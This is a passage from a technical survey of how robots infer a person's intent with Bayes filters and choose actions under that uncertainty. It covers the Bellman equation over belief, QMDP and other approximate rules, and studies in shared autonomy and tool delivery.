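The miscount also affects inference. Suppose θ records whether the person is indifferent or finds the left path nine times as attractive as any path on the right, and the robot considers both equally likely. With one path on the left and three on the right, the Boltzmann model gives a left turn a probability of 0.75 if the person prefers the left path and 0.25 if the person is indifferent. A single left turn therefore raises the belief in a preference from 0.5 to 0.75. If the three right-hand paths are counted as one, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, and the belief rises only to 0.64.

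A real robot arm can follow infinitely many paths, so software has to work with a sample of them. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed arm carrying a mug through several tasks, including one where they kept it away from a laptop. The researchers then inferred the feature weights repeatedly, using a different sample of paths each time. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent estimates than the Boltzmann model with samples of up to 100 paths, but the difference disappeared at 300. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent at the smallest sample size. The study measured only consistency, not accuracy, because the participants' true weights were unknown.

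### Intent that drifts

A robot can allow for changes of mind by adding back the prediction step that a latent MDP leaves out. Huang and colleagues assume that the person keeps the same intent from one update to the next with probability κ and otherwise switches to one of the other m − 1 possibilities, all equally likely. Before each new observation, the belief becomes:

b⁻(θ) = κ b(θ) + (1 − κ)(1 − b(θ)) / (m − 1)

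Making the belief react faster to a change of mind lowers the certainty it can reach. In the earlier bench example, a 5% chance of a change of mind (κ = 0.95) limited the belief in A to 0.98. A 20% chance (κ = 0.8) limits it to about 0.92. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in its choice of evidence. Comparing only the direction of a person's command with each goal made the belief sensitive to noise, while a smoother measure of similarity responded slowly when the goal changed. The system uses a weighted mix of the two.

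A person's intent sometimes changes at predictable moments, such as when they finish a subtask. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid world in which θ is whichever of nine subtasks the person is heading for. When the person finishes one, the robot drops its old belief and simulates where they are likely to go next. The human model is simpler than the Boltzmann model. The person makes the best of four moves with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025, so a serious mistake is as likely as a trivial one.

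The robot's belief in the true subtask rose toward 1 as the simulated person moved, but this hardly affected its average return. The return was 776 when the robot knew the person's intent, 775 when it inferred the intent, and 773 when it treated every subtask as equally likely throughout. A high return in that task is therefore poor evidence that the inference works.

In long tasks, some of what a person did before changing their mind may still be useful. Someone who switches to making a chocolate dessert can still use the bowl they cleaned, but not the lettuce they washed. Neither a filter that forgets steadily nor one that never forgets can keep one of these actions and discard the other. In *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), the robot tracks several subsets of the person's past actions and compares them with a stored collection of ways to cook up to 30 recipes.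 If no subset fits any recipe, the robot concludes that the goal has changed. It then searches for a new explanation, first discarding the actions that appear in the fewest recipes. The method found the new goal faster than three comparison methods, two of which assumed that goals never change. However, it assumes that the collection contains every goal, so the robot would mistake a person cooking something unlisted for someone who had changed their mind.

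### An open-ended set of goals

Nobody can list everything a person might want in a kitchen or workshop, so two recent systems use a large language model to propose goals during the task.

Fu and colleagues infer a person's intent with a particle filter, a Bayes filter that keeps a changing collection of guesses. A language model reads a description of the scene and repeatedly suggests goals, such as "open the oven." The robot groups suggestions that mean the same thing and stops collecting them when it estimates at most a 5% chance that the next one would be new. It sets each goal's starting probability by how often the goal was suggested. The 5% limit applies to what the language model would suggest, which may differ from what people want.

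Joystick commands then update the belief through a Boltzmann model, in which Q measures how well the command lines up with the motion the robot would make for each goal. The robot helps only when the belief in one goal exceeds 0.8, and its own motion then makes up a tenth of the blend with the person's command. If the command points away from the motion for every goal, the robot stops helping.

Eleven of the 12 people who tried the system preferred it to steering alone and to two other assistants. With it, they completed about as many tasks in about the same time as when they steered alone, but spent less of that time working the joystick.

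*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes BALI, a system that infers a person's goal from speech as well as actions. A person might ask for a sweet, healthy breakfast and then fetch oats. A language model lists dishes that fit both the request and the actions so far, and scores each one. The robot asks a question when the entropy of its belief exceeds a penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after the last question and then falls. It picks the question whose answer should reduce the entropy most, such as whether the dish is warm or chilled.

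The researchers ran 967 simulated cooking sessions in which the robot did not know the list of 30 possible recipes.

| Method | Steps at which the top guess was right | Unneeded steps per session |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 49.8% | 11.8 |
| Dialogue only | 56.7% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, larger language model | 78.9% | 3.1 |

Combining actions with language barely improved the accuracy of the top guess over dialogue alone. It cut unneeded steps by more than half, but some of that gain comes from planning, because the dialogue-only method does not look ahead. Most of the gain in accuracy came from asking questions, about two per session. The simulated cooks made no mistakes and never changed their minds. The researchers ran three trials on a physical arm with members of their own group, and the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation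 at each step.

A complete list of goals still helps when one exists. When a version of BALI that could ask questions was given all 30 recipes and a classifier trained on 300,000 example sequences, it guessed correctly at 95% of steps and took no unnecessary steps.

### Hypotheses written by hand and hypotheses learned from data

A designer can write the hypotheses by hand, listing the values of θ and supplying a human model for each. This can take little data. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* calibrates its goal filter on 1,968 cursor movements with known targets. The resulting belief is easy to interpret. At the bench, b(A) = 0.94 means the robot assigns a probability of 0.94 to the person wanting part A, so it can look up the reward for delivering A, and the person can confirm or deny wanting it.

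*Anticipatory Bayesian Policy Selection for Online Adaptation of Collaborative Robots* (Görür, Rosman and Albayrak, 2019) defines 16 extreme types of worker by varying expertise, stamina, attention and willingness to accept help. Each type was run against 20 robot policies for 50 tasks, a total of 16,000 tasks, to learn what each combination looks like. A robot facing an unfamiliar worker then updates its belief over the 16 types after every task and picks a policy to match. By the sixth task, it performed almost as well as the best policy for that worker. When the worker changed every 30 tasks, the robot received 58.8% fewer warnings to back off than it did with the single policy that had done best overall. All the workers, including the unfamiliar ones, were simulated.

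The researchers regard a new worker as a blend of the known types, so a belief of 0.6 in "tired beginner" describes how much the worker resembles that type. Under Bayes' rule, however, 0.6 is still the probability that the worker is exactly that type.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* does without hand-written types. Its setting is a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together. The researchers recorded simulated players and trained a neural network to compress each stretch of play into a short list of numbers from which it could predict the player's next actions. They sorted these lists into K clusters and trained an agent to cooperate with partners from each. During a game, every cluster c has a weight w(c), which the agent updates in two steps:

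w(c) ← w(c) × P(partner's action | c)^η, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

w(c) ← (1 − α) w(c) + α/K

The first line is Bayes' rule when η = 1. The second line has the same effect as the drift step above, with κ = 1 − α + α/K. When the researchers swapped the simulated partner halfway through a game, an agent without the second line's update failed to adjust and scored lower from then on.

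This approach needs no labels and, in this case, no human data, but it does need many varied simulated partners and about a day of training on a server. In an online study with 119 people, teams with the agent scored higher than teams with either of two comparison agents. According to the paper, the agent can adapt only to partners who behave much like those in its training data.

A learned cluster isn't labeled with an intent, so a weight of 0.94 means only that one cluster has recently predicted the partner's behavior better than the others. That may be enough in a game where both players share a visible score. At the bench, however, the designer has to set a penalty of 20 for bringing the wrong part, and knowing that the partner fits cluster 3 isn't enough to determine which part is wrong.

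## Choosing an action while intent is uncertain

Given a belief such as b(A) = 0.94, the robot still has to weigh a likely success against a serious mistake and decide whether another look at the person's hand is worth the delay. The Bayes-optimal policy does both by maximizing expected return under the robot's belief, taking into account what the robot will learn as it acts. Computing this policy is often too slow, so most robots use a rule that takes less computation, and some of these rules do badly even on a problem as small as the bench.

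### The Bellman equation over state and belief

A Bellman equation defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best action afterwards. Lee and colleagues write it for a latent MDP by adding the belief to the state:

Q(s, b, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) R_θ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, b, a) max_a′ Q(s′, b′, a′)

Here R_θ(s, a) is the expected reward of action a under θ, and P(s′ | s, b, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) T_θ(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching s′, averaged over the belief. The Bayes filter computes the new belief b′ after the robot observes s′. Because b′ appears inside the maximum, the robot can choose differently after different observations.

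The first term is the average reward the robot can expect if it computes its belief from a correct model, because the belief then gives the true probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues give this explanation in response to the objection that the term seems to reward the robot for merely believing that it is in a good situation. If the model is wrong, the equation still produces a policy, but the robot may not receive the return that the equation predicts.

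### Solving the bench

At the bench, γ is 1, and b stands for b(A). Bringing A is worth 10b − 20(1 − b) = 30b − 20, and bringing B is worth 10 − 30b. Standing aside is worth 0. When b is 0.5, bringing either part is worth −5, so a robot that had to act immediately would stand aside.

Watching costs 1 and changes the belief. Since A and B are symmetrical, only the lead matters, meaning how many more times the hand has moved toward one part than toward the other. The first movement always produces a lead of one, where the belief is 0.8. As in the entropy calculation, the next movement extends the lead with probability 0.68 and cancels it with probability 0.32. If the robot brings the part at a lead of two, where the belief is 0.941, it expects 8.24. The Bellman equation then gives two equations with two unknowns:

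V(0.5) = −1 + V(0.8)

V(0.8) = −1 + 0.68 × 8.24 + 0.32 × V(0.5)

The solution is V(0.5) = 5.29 and V(0.8) = 6.29. To confirm that a lead of two is right, the robot compares acting with watching at beliefs 0.5 and 0.8.

| Lead | Belief in the leading part | Value of bringing it now | Value of watching first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −5 | 5.29 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 6.29 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 8.24 | 7.78 |
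| 3 | 0.985 | 9.54 | 8.54 |

The robot does better to keep watching while the lead is zero or one, and to bring the part once the lead reaches two. Kaelbling and colleagues found the same stopping rule for the tiger problem. A robot that follows this rule watches 2.94 movements on average and brings the right part 16 times out of 17, so its average reward is 10 × 0.941 − 20 × 0.059 − 2.94 = 5.29.

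A deadline lowers the best expected return. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) uses V_d(b) for the best expected return from belief b with d steps left. At even odds, V₁ is 0 because the robot has time only to act. V₂ is 3, V₃ is 3.6 and V₄ is 4.56, and V_d approaches 5.29 as d increases.

### Why watching needs no bonus

The reward table includes no reward for learning, but watching is useful because it lets the robot choose better afterwards. At even odds, the best immediate action has an expected reward of 0. After the robot observes one movement, its belief is 0.8 for one of the two parts, and bringing that part has an expected reward of 4. Watching once therefore reduces the reward by 1 but raises the expected reward of acting afterwards from 0 to 4.

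Kaelbling and colleagues explain this by the shape of the value function. The value of the best immediate action on the bench is 0 for beliefs between b = 1/3 and b = 2/3 and climbs to 10 at each end. An observation moves the robot to one of several possible beliefs, whose average, weighted by their probabilities, is the present belief. Because the curve bends upward, the average value at those beliefs is never below the value at the present belief. Information therefore never lowers the expected value, apart from any reward lost in getting it, but it is worth nothing if the robot would choose the same action after every possible observation.

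*Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines the value of information as the expected return of the information-gathering action minus that of the best alternative. Watching at the bench has a value of information of 5.29 at the start, 2.29 at a lead of one and −0.46 at a lead of two.

If the hand moves toward the wanted part only 60% of the time, one look raises the robot's belief in the likelier part from 0.5 to 0.6. Bringing that part would then have an expected value of −2, so the robot would still stand aside. Repeated looks would eventually identify the part, but they would lose more reward than the delivery could gain, so the Bayes-optimal robot stands aside without looking.

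Adding a bonus for changes in belief can distort these choices. In simulation, Lee and colleagues tested a bonus proportional to the expected change in the robot's belief. In one task, the robot had to get through a wall with four doors, any of which might be closed. The penalty was 1 for sensing the doors and 10 for crashing into one. With a large bonus, the robot crashed more often, because a crash reveals for certain that a door is closed. A similar bonus of 10 times the belief change would make the bench robot keep watching at a lead of two, because the expected bonus there is 1.33 and the extra look loses only 0.46.

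Two other learning algorithms in the same experiments learned nothing useful in the door task or in two mazes until the researchers added a bonus reward. An algorithm that is still searching for a solution may need this bonus to learn that sensing is worthwhile, even though the equation does not require it.

### Four cheaper rules

All four rules below avoid planning over future beliefs. The first three rely on experts. An expert is a policy computed by solving an ordinary MDP as if one value of θ were known to be true.

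| Rule | How it chooses | On the bench | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest θ | Follows the expert for the θ with the highest b(θ) | Brings a part at once | −5 |
| Sampled θ | Draws a θ with probability b(θ) and follows its expert | Brings a part at once | −5 |
| QMDP | Takes the action with the highest Σ_θ b(θ) Q_θ(s, a) | Watches until the lead is three | 4.69 |
| Worst case | Picks the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad | Stands aside | 0 |

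The robot can follow the expert policy for the likeliest θ. The expert policy for A brings A immediately, because watching gains nothing when θ is already known, and the policy for B does the same with B. At even odds, the robot's expected reward is 30 × 0.5 − 20 = −5 whichever policy it follows. Standing aside would be better, but neither policy ever does that.

Designers often repair this rule by making the robot wait until the probability of one θ reaches a threshold. In the bench example, a threshold of 0.9 requires a lead of two movements and gives the full expected return of 5.29. A threshold of 0.75 gives 3, and one of 0.95 gives 4.69. If the movements were only 60% reliable, the robot would watch about 25 movements on average before reaching the 0.9 threshold, and its expected return would be −17.6.

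Sampling θ from the belief also gives an expected reward of −5 at even odds. When the belief is uneven, sampling does worse than following the most likely θ because it sometimes draws the less likely one. At b = 0.8, the sampling robot brings A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, so its expected reward is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−14) = 0.4, compared with 4 for following the most likely θ.

*Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced QMDP, a rule that scores each action under every θ and averages the scores. The score Q_θ(s, a) is the robot's return if it takes a in state s and then follows the expert for θ. (In the Boltzmann model, the same symbol stood for the value of the person's actions.) Averaging the scores amounts to assuming that all uncertainty disappears after the next step.

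On the bench, QMDP assumes that one look will reveal which part to bring and that the robot will then earn 10, so it values watching at −1 + 10 = 9, whatever the belief. Bringing A has a higher value only if 30b − 20 > 9, or b > 0.967. A lead of two gives b = 0.941, so the robot keeps watching until the lead is three. It then brings the right part 64 times out of 65, for an average reward of 9.54, but it watches 4.85 movements on average, which reduces the net reward to 9.54 − 4.85 = 4.69.

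QMDP's optimism can make the robot wait far too long. When each movement is 60% reliable as a sign of intent, QMDP still assigns watching a value of 9. The robot would keep watching until one intent led by nine movements, which would take about 43 movements on average and give an expected return of about −33. The Bayes-optimal robot stands aside and gets a return of 0.

The survey *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that QMDP never underestimates the value of a belief, and that it overestimates by less than a simpler method that assumes the robot already knows the state. On the bench at even odds, the true value is 5.29, QMDP gives 9, and the simpler method gives 10.

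The usual criticism of QMDP is that it never chooses actions in order to gather information. According to *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025), any reduction in uncertainty under this rule is incidental. In the bench example, QMDP makes the robot watch more than it should, but it would assign the same value of 9 to any delay that costs 1, even one that reveals nothing. Suppose the robot could also look away for a step at a cost of 0.5. QMDP would value looking away at 9.5 and choose it over watching. The robot's belief would stay at 0.5, so it would look away at every step.

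*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) makes the stronger criticism that planners of this family do not take actions that are missing from every expert's policy. The bench example is a counterexample, because QMDP watches and neither expert does. Watching is second best under both values of θ, but QMDP averages each action's value over θ, and an action that is always second best can have a higher average than either expert's first choice.

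A planner's name does not reliably indicate which rule the robot uses to choose an action. *Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (2026) describes gentle forces that help people learn a movement. It calls its planner QMDP, but the planner's last step samples a state from the belief and takes the best action for that state. On the bench, that procedure would earn −5 instead of 4.69.

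A designer may prefer a worst-case rule, which ignores probabilities and considers only the worst outcome of each action. Bringing a part could yield a reward of −20 no matter what the robot has observed, because a person who wants B may still move toward A any number of times in a row. Standing aside always yields 0, so the robot would stand aside even at b(A) = 0.999, where bringing A has an expected reward of 9.97.

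This differs from maximising the expected return under the worst θ, the criterion for which Brice and colleagues proved their complexity result. The policy that waits for a lead of two earns 5.29 on average whether the person wants A or B, and no policy does better under both. By that criterion, the cautious robot should act exactly as the Bayes-optimal robot does. A designer who asks for worst-case protection must therefore specify whether the worst case covers only θ or also misleading evidence.

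### One pot of gold and many tigers

Lee and colleagues use a small puzzle to show how much reward a robot can lose by sampling. The robot starts at the root of a tree and goes left or right at each fork until it reaches a leaf. One leaf holds a pot of gold that gives a reward of 100, and every other leaf holds a tiger that gives a penalty of 10. At the start, the robot can also accept a penalty of 0.1 to learn exactly where the gold is.

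With three forks there are eight leaves, so θ has eight equally likely values. A robot that samples θ walks straight to the leaf it has drawn and earns 100/8 − 10 × 7/8 = 3.75 on average in the first episode, whereas a robot that senses first earns 99.9. The sampling robot never senses because it acts as if the sampled θ were correct, and so as if it already knew where the gold is.

Sampling makes more sense if the gold stays in the same place over many episodes. The robot then rules out each leaf where it meets a tiger and makes 3.5 mistakes on average before it finds the gold. Each mistake earns 110 less reward than finding the gold, for an average total loss of 385, which is small if a thousand episodes follow. But the average number of mistakes roughly doubles with each extra fork, reaching about 511 at ten forks. A robot that gets only one episode with a person has no later episodes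 in which to make up for a mistake.

The other rules rank differently on the tree than at the bench. Following the likeliest θ is as bad as sampling, since all eight values are equally likely. QMDP chooses to sense because it values sensing at 99.9 and going left at 45, the average of 100 and −10. The worst-case rule also chooses to sense, because one look rules out every tiger. At the bench it did nothing because the evidence there never rules anything out.

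### Helping before the goal is clear

The best-known use of QMDP with people is in shared autonomy, where a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and software adds its own motion to help.

Many such systems, like the one Fu and colleagues built, predict the goal first and help only once the prediction is confident. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) proposed helping with all the likely goals at once. If every object is ahead of the gripper, moving forward is useful whichever one the person wants. If the gripper is midway between two equally likely objects, no motion helps with both, and the software leaves the person to steer.

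The method treats the person's goal as the hidden part of a POMDP and uses the QMDP average:

Q(s, b, u, a) ≈ Σ_θ b(θ) Q_θ(s, u, a)

Here u is the joystick command and a is the robot's added motion. The values are costs, so the robot looks for the lowest one. The researchers also call this rule "hindsight optimization", although *Hindsight is Only 50/50* treats hindsight optimization and QMDP as separate methods and notes that QMDP gives the tighter bound.

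Two simplifications make the calculation fast enough for the software to update its help 50 times a second. The software computes each Q_θ as if the person were about to let go of the joystick and leave the robot to finish. It also uses a cost that depends only on the gripper's distance from the target. This cost is constant when the gripper is far away and falls linearly to zero over the last stretch. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023) summarises the resulting motion as an average of the best paths to the goals, weighted by each goal's probability.

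The Bayes filter uses only the joystick commands and ignores where the arm has gone. Otherwise the robot would move toward a likely goal, count that movement as evidence for the goal, and become certain without enough evidence from the person.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) reports the original grasping study again and adds two more.

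| Task | People analysed | Objective results for the QMDP method | What people thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp one of three objects | 10 | Faster than predict-then-act, with less joystick input | Leaned toward predict-then-act, not significantly |
| Spear one of three bites of food | 22 | Faster than predict-then-act and direct control, with more successes | Ranked it above predict-then-act |
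| Wrap gifts beside a robot | 26 | No time within 8 cm of the person's hand, but slower overall | No difference between methods |

In the grasping study, all ten participants had worked with robots before. They noticed that the new method was quicker, but they felt less in control, and one disliked the feeling that the arm had "a mind of its own". Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (predict-then-act) to 7 (the new method), though with so few people this could be chance.

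The feeding task was harder because the joystick could control only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, and people had to press a button to switch between pairs. The predict-then-act method took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help, whereas people using the QMDP method finished the whole alignment in 18.5 seconds. Turning the fork to point down was the slow part, but every bite required it, so the robot could do it without knowing which bite the person wanted. Eight of the 22 participants never had to press the button. Full autonomy was faster still, but people complained that it chose the bite itself.

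In the gift-wrapping study, the person tied ribbons around four boxes while a two-armed robot stamped them, and the two could not work on the same box at once. This study is closest to the bench, because the robot had to keep out of the person's way. The predict-then-act robot spent 0.44% of the time within 8 cm of the person's hand, and the QMDP robot spent none. But the QMDP robot was slower, averaging 65.9 seconds per trial against 60.6. The predict-then-act robot stopped tracking the person once it had picked a box, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from averaging over goals and how much from continuing to watch.

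### When the QMDP assumption holds

QMDP suits teleoperation because the person has to move the joystick anyway, so the robot learns about the goal from each command without taking any special action. Early mistakes also matter little, since a few centimetres in the wrong direction are easy to reverse. Javdani and colleagues add that a robot would probably annoy people if it steered them into positions that revealed their goal or kept asking them questions. They expect QMDP to perform poorly where a robot has to do something extra to learn the goal.

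The three studies show that helping with several goals beats waiting for confidence. None of them compared QMDP with a planner that accounts for the value of information, so they can't show how close QMDP comes to Bayes-optimal behaviour.

In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) searched for failures by simulating thousands of object layouts and joystick paths. Some failures were predictable, such as those caused by very noisy steering toward one of two neighbouring bottles. In another failure, one bottle stood directly behind the other, and the robot stopped at the front bottle although the simulated person was steering almost perfectly toward the back one.

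The robot failed to reach the right bottle because of the distance cost, which the software used both to plan and to interpret the person's commands. Because this cost falls near an object, the belief shifted toward whichever bottle the gripper was passing. The robot then became overconfident and cancelled the person's gentler commands. When the researchers removed the falling part of the cost, the robot reached the right bottle. They also found that pushing the joystick all the way freed the arm, so a real person could still have reached the goal, but only by pushing against the robot's assistance. The fault was in the human model, so a perfect planner using the same model would have failed too.

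Similarly, when the camera in the feeding study misjudged the position of a bite, some participants tried to correct the fork with the joystick, but the robot kept pulling it back to the wrong spot. The right position was not among the robot's possible targets, so no joystick command could count as evidence for it.

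## Computing such policies for real robots

A computer can solve the bench problem by checking a fine grid of beliefs, but this approach fails for a car that has to get past six pedestrians. If each pedestrian might be heading for any of four places, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations of goals, and the car can choose any steering angle and acceleration within its limits. Robots therefore use approximations to the Bayes-optimal policy. Some search for a good action at run time, starting from their current belief. Others use a neural network, trained beforehand in simulation, to turn any state and belief directly into an action.

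### Searching at run time

Nguyen, Katt and colleagues (2023), in *On-Robot Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, used search for robots that bring tools to people. They first separated what the designer knows from what the robot has to learn. An engineer can simulate quite accurately how a wheeled robot crosses a room, but cannot know in which order a particular worker will want the tools. The researchers therefore split the state into a robot part s_r and a human part s_h, and split the transition function in the same way:

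T(s, a, s′) = T_robot(s_r, a, s_r′) × T_human(s, a, s_h′)

They showed that if the prior splits like this, so does the posterior. The robot can keep its simulator for T_robot and use each observation to learn only about T_human.

The belief is a collection of particles, each of which combines a guess about the hidden state with a neural network that predicts the worker's behaviour. Three tools can come in six orders, so the researchers trained six sets of networks, each on simulated episodes with one of the orders. This does not scale well, because eight tools would need 40,320 sets.

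After every action, the robot updates its belief by rejection sampling:

1. Draw a particle at random.
2. Use it to simulate the action the robot has just taken.
3. Keep the updated particle if the simulated observation matches the real one, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until the new collection is full.

Suppose the bench robot starts with 500 particles for A and 500 for B, and the hand moves toward A. About 80% of the simulations with an A particle produce that movement, but only 20% of those with a B particle do. About 80% of the particles the robot keeps are therefore A particles, which matches the 0.8 that Bayes' rule gives.

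After a real observation during the task, the program also adjusts each surviving network slightly so that it assigns that observation a higher probability, and it carries the adjusted networks over to the next episode. The robot can therefore refine its hypotheses as well as choose among them.

The robot picks each action using Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation draws a particle from the belief and plays out a possible future. The program records the average return of each action after each sequence of observations, and it runs more simulations of the actions that have done well so far. The robot then takes the action with the highest average return from the current belief, and the program builds a new tree at the next decision.

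Sampling one θ and following its expert did badly at the bench. Tree search also samples θ, but it averages over many samples, and its choices within the tree can depend only on what the robot would have observed. At even odds, bringing A earns 10 in about half of the simulations and −20 in the others, for an average of −5. Watching leads to branches where the robot has more evidence, so watching has a higher average. With enough simulations, these averages approach the values from the Bellman equation.

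With fewer simulations, the search can choose the wrong action when two actions have similar values. At a lead of two, bringing the part is worth only 0.46 more than watching again. If the search tries bringing the part in 512 simulations, their average will typically be off by about 0.3, so the robot may sometimes watch again when it should bring the part, though this mistake loses little value.

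### Delivering tools to people

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method in a 5 by 7 metre lab. One robot picked tools from a table and put them in the basket of a second, wheeled robot, which drove them to a worker. The tools were a clamp, a pack of sandpaper and a tape measure. Each correct delivery earned a reward of 100, each time step subtracted 1, and fetching a tool carried an extra penalty that depended on how long it took. The wheeled robot could observe the worker's progress only from the work area.

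The robot started with a uniform prior over the six possible tool orders. In the first episode it collected all three tools before driving over, so it was sure to have the right one. In the second it took two tools and came back for the third. By the third episode it was bringing one tool at a time in the right order, which was the best policy because the worker could use only one at a time. Its return was then close to that of a planner given the order from the start.

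A second task had two workers who needed the same tools in a known order but worked at different speeds, which the robot did not know. Each step of waiting carried a penalty of 30 for the faster worker and 10 for the slower one. Within ten episodes, the robot matched a planner that knew the speeds. It had learned to carry two copies of the same tool and serve the faster worker first.

These averages over five runs per task show that a robot can learn a worker's habits in a few deliveries, but it did so by keeping what it had learned from one episode to the next. If a worker appears only once, only the first episode matters, and in that episode the robot relied on its prior and made a reasonable but inefficient delivery.

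In simulation, the researchers compared their method with DreamerV2, a reinforcement learning program that learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside it. DreamerV2 needed about 1,000 episodes to reach the return that the Bayesian robot reached in five. For the task with two workers, the figures were 2,500 and ten. Much of this advantage comes from the prior, since the Bayesian robot began with networks trained on every possible order, while DreamerV2 started untrained. The advantage is fair when a designer can list the possibilities, but it does not show that Bayesian updating would be hundreds of times faster without the list.

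Each decision used 1,024 simulations and took about 2.5 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a robot about to drive across a room, but a person can reach for a part in less time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest training a faster network to imitate the planner's choices.

### Training a policy on beliefs

A robot that has to react quickly can do its planning before the task starts. Lee, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty*, train a neural network whose inputs are the state and the belief. The method, BPO for short, repeats three steps:

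1. Draw a value of θ from the prior and start a simulated episode with it.
2. At every time step, update the belief with a Bayes filter, give the state and belief to the network, and carry out the action it chooses.
3. After a batch of episodes, adjust the network so that actions followed by better-than-expected returns become more likely.

The simulator has access to θ, but the network receives only the belief. If looking before acting leads to higher returns across many values of θ, training makes the policy more likely to look first. At run time, the robot needs only one filter update and one pass through the network per step.

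The filter must describe the belief with a fixed number of values. For a continuous θ, such as a person's walking speed, the designer can divide the range into bins and store one probability for each. Using many bins produces a long list of probabilities that can obscure the few numbers describing the state. BPO therefore compresses the state and the belief separately, into summaries of equal size, before combining them. In a test with 1,000 bins, separate compression raised the average return from 232 to 360. With ten bins the gain was smaller, from 355 to 374. Even with separate compression, using very many bins gave slightly worse results than using a moderate number.

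Lee and colleagues compared BPO with two methods that do not use the full belief. One gives its network only the most likely θ, and the other ignores θ and trains mostly on the cases where it does worst.

| Average return | Full belief (BPO) | Likeliest θ only | Trained on worst cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tiger problem | 17.9 | −9.8 | −19.9 |
| Reaching a goal in poor light | −167 | −746 | −1,891 |
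| Running with unknown body measurements | 115.6 | 108.9 | 107.0 |

In the tiger problem, a near-optimal planner scored 19.0, so BPO came close to the best possible result. The network that received only the most likely θ opened a door as soon as one side became more probable. The worst-case network only listened, and its score of −19.9 is the discounted sum of the penalties for 100 listens.

In the second task, the robot did not know exactly where it was, and its position readings were most accurate near a light. BPO learned to go toward the light before heading for the goal, while the other two went straight to the goal. In the running task, every stride gave information about the body, so the robot needed no such detour and the most likely θ was almost as useful as the full belief. A full belief is therefore most valuable when the robot must take extra actions to gather evidence, as it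 must at the bench.

### Correcting a group of experts

BPO has to learn the task itself as well as how to handle uncertainty. In a maze with a hidden goal, for instance, it has to learn to get through the maze. Lee and colleagues avoided this in their 2020 method, Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization (BRPO), by starting from experts. Each expert is fairly easy to build because an ordinary motion planner can often find the route once θ is known.

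BRPO combines the experts' advice into one recommendation. One way is to average their actions, weighted by the belief:

a_e = Σ_θ b(θ) π_θ(s)

Here π_θ(s) is the action of the expert for θ in state s. Suppose part A lies to the left of the arm and part B to the right, and each expert would move the arm 4 cm toward its own part. When b(A) is 0.8, the average is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 cm to the left. When b(A) is 0.5, the average is zero and the arm does not move. The average never includes a look at the person's hand, because each expert is for a known θ and does not need to look.

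A neural network then takes the state, the belief and the experts' recommendation a_e, and outputs a correction a_r, called the residual. The robot carries out a_e + a_r. The correction can be small when the belief puts nearly all its probability on one latent MDP, because the recommendation is then usually good. If the probability is spread over several MDPs, the correction can slow the robot down, move it somewhere safer or switch on a sensor.

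Training follows the same loop as BPO but adjusts only the corrections. The program draws θ, runs a simulated episode, updates the belief at every step and improves the network after each batch. The experts must stay fixed throughout training and compute their recommendations quickly, because the robot queries them during the task. Lee and colleagues found that the experts' speed often mattered more than the quality of their initial recommendations.

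#### Why better corrections make a better robot

The network learns to choose a_r, but the robot is judged on a_e + a_r. To show that improving one improves the other, Lee and colleagues treat the experts as part of the network's surroundings. The effect is like steering a boat in a current. The current pushes the boat at every moment, and the pilot learns which adjustments work given that push. For the network, the probability of reaching s′ after a correction a_r is

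T_res(s, a_r, s′) = Σ_{a_e} π_e(a_e | s) T(s, a_e + a_r, s′)

where π_e(a_e | s) is the probability that the experts recommend a_e. The state s here includes the belief. Because the experts are fixed, these probabilities do not change during training, so the corrections have an ordinary MDP of their own.

The proof compares this residual MDP with the original problem. Both have the same initial state distribution. At every later step, each next state has the same probability in both, because both sum over the same combinations of advice and correction. Any sequence of states is therefore equally likely in both. If the reward depends only on the states, the expected returns are also equal, so any gain in the residual MDP is an equal gain in the original.

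If the training algorithm never makes the corrections worse, the robot's overall policy never gets worse either. But BRPO uses PPO, which only approximates the objective that guarantees this. Training also starts from the experts plus random corrections from the untrained network, and in some experiments this combination was worse than the experts alone. Training can also stop at a policy that no small change would improve, even though a very different policy would do better.

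Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Scalable Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2020), applies the same idea to QMDP, but the network corrects the experts' values instead of their actions. It was tested on a grid with eight rocks, each good or bad, which the robot could inspect before picking one up. QMDP earned 16.6 on average, the corrected version 19.3, and a near-optimal planner 21.5. The correction closed a little over half the gap between QMDP and the planner.

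### Pedestrians, mazes and doors

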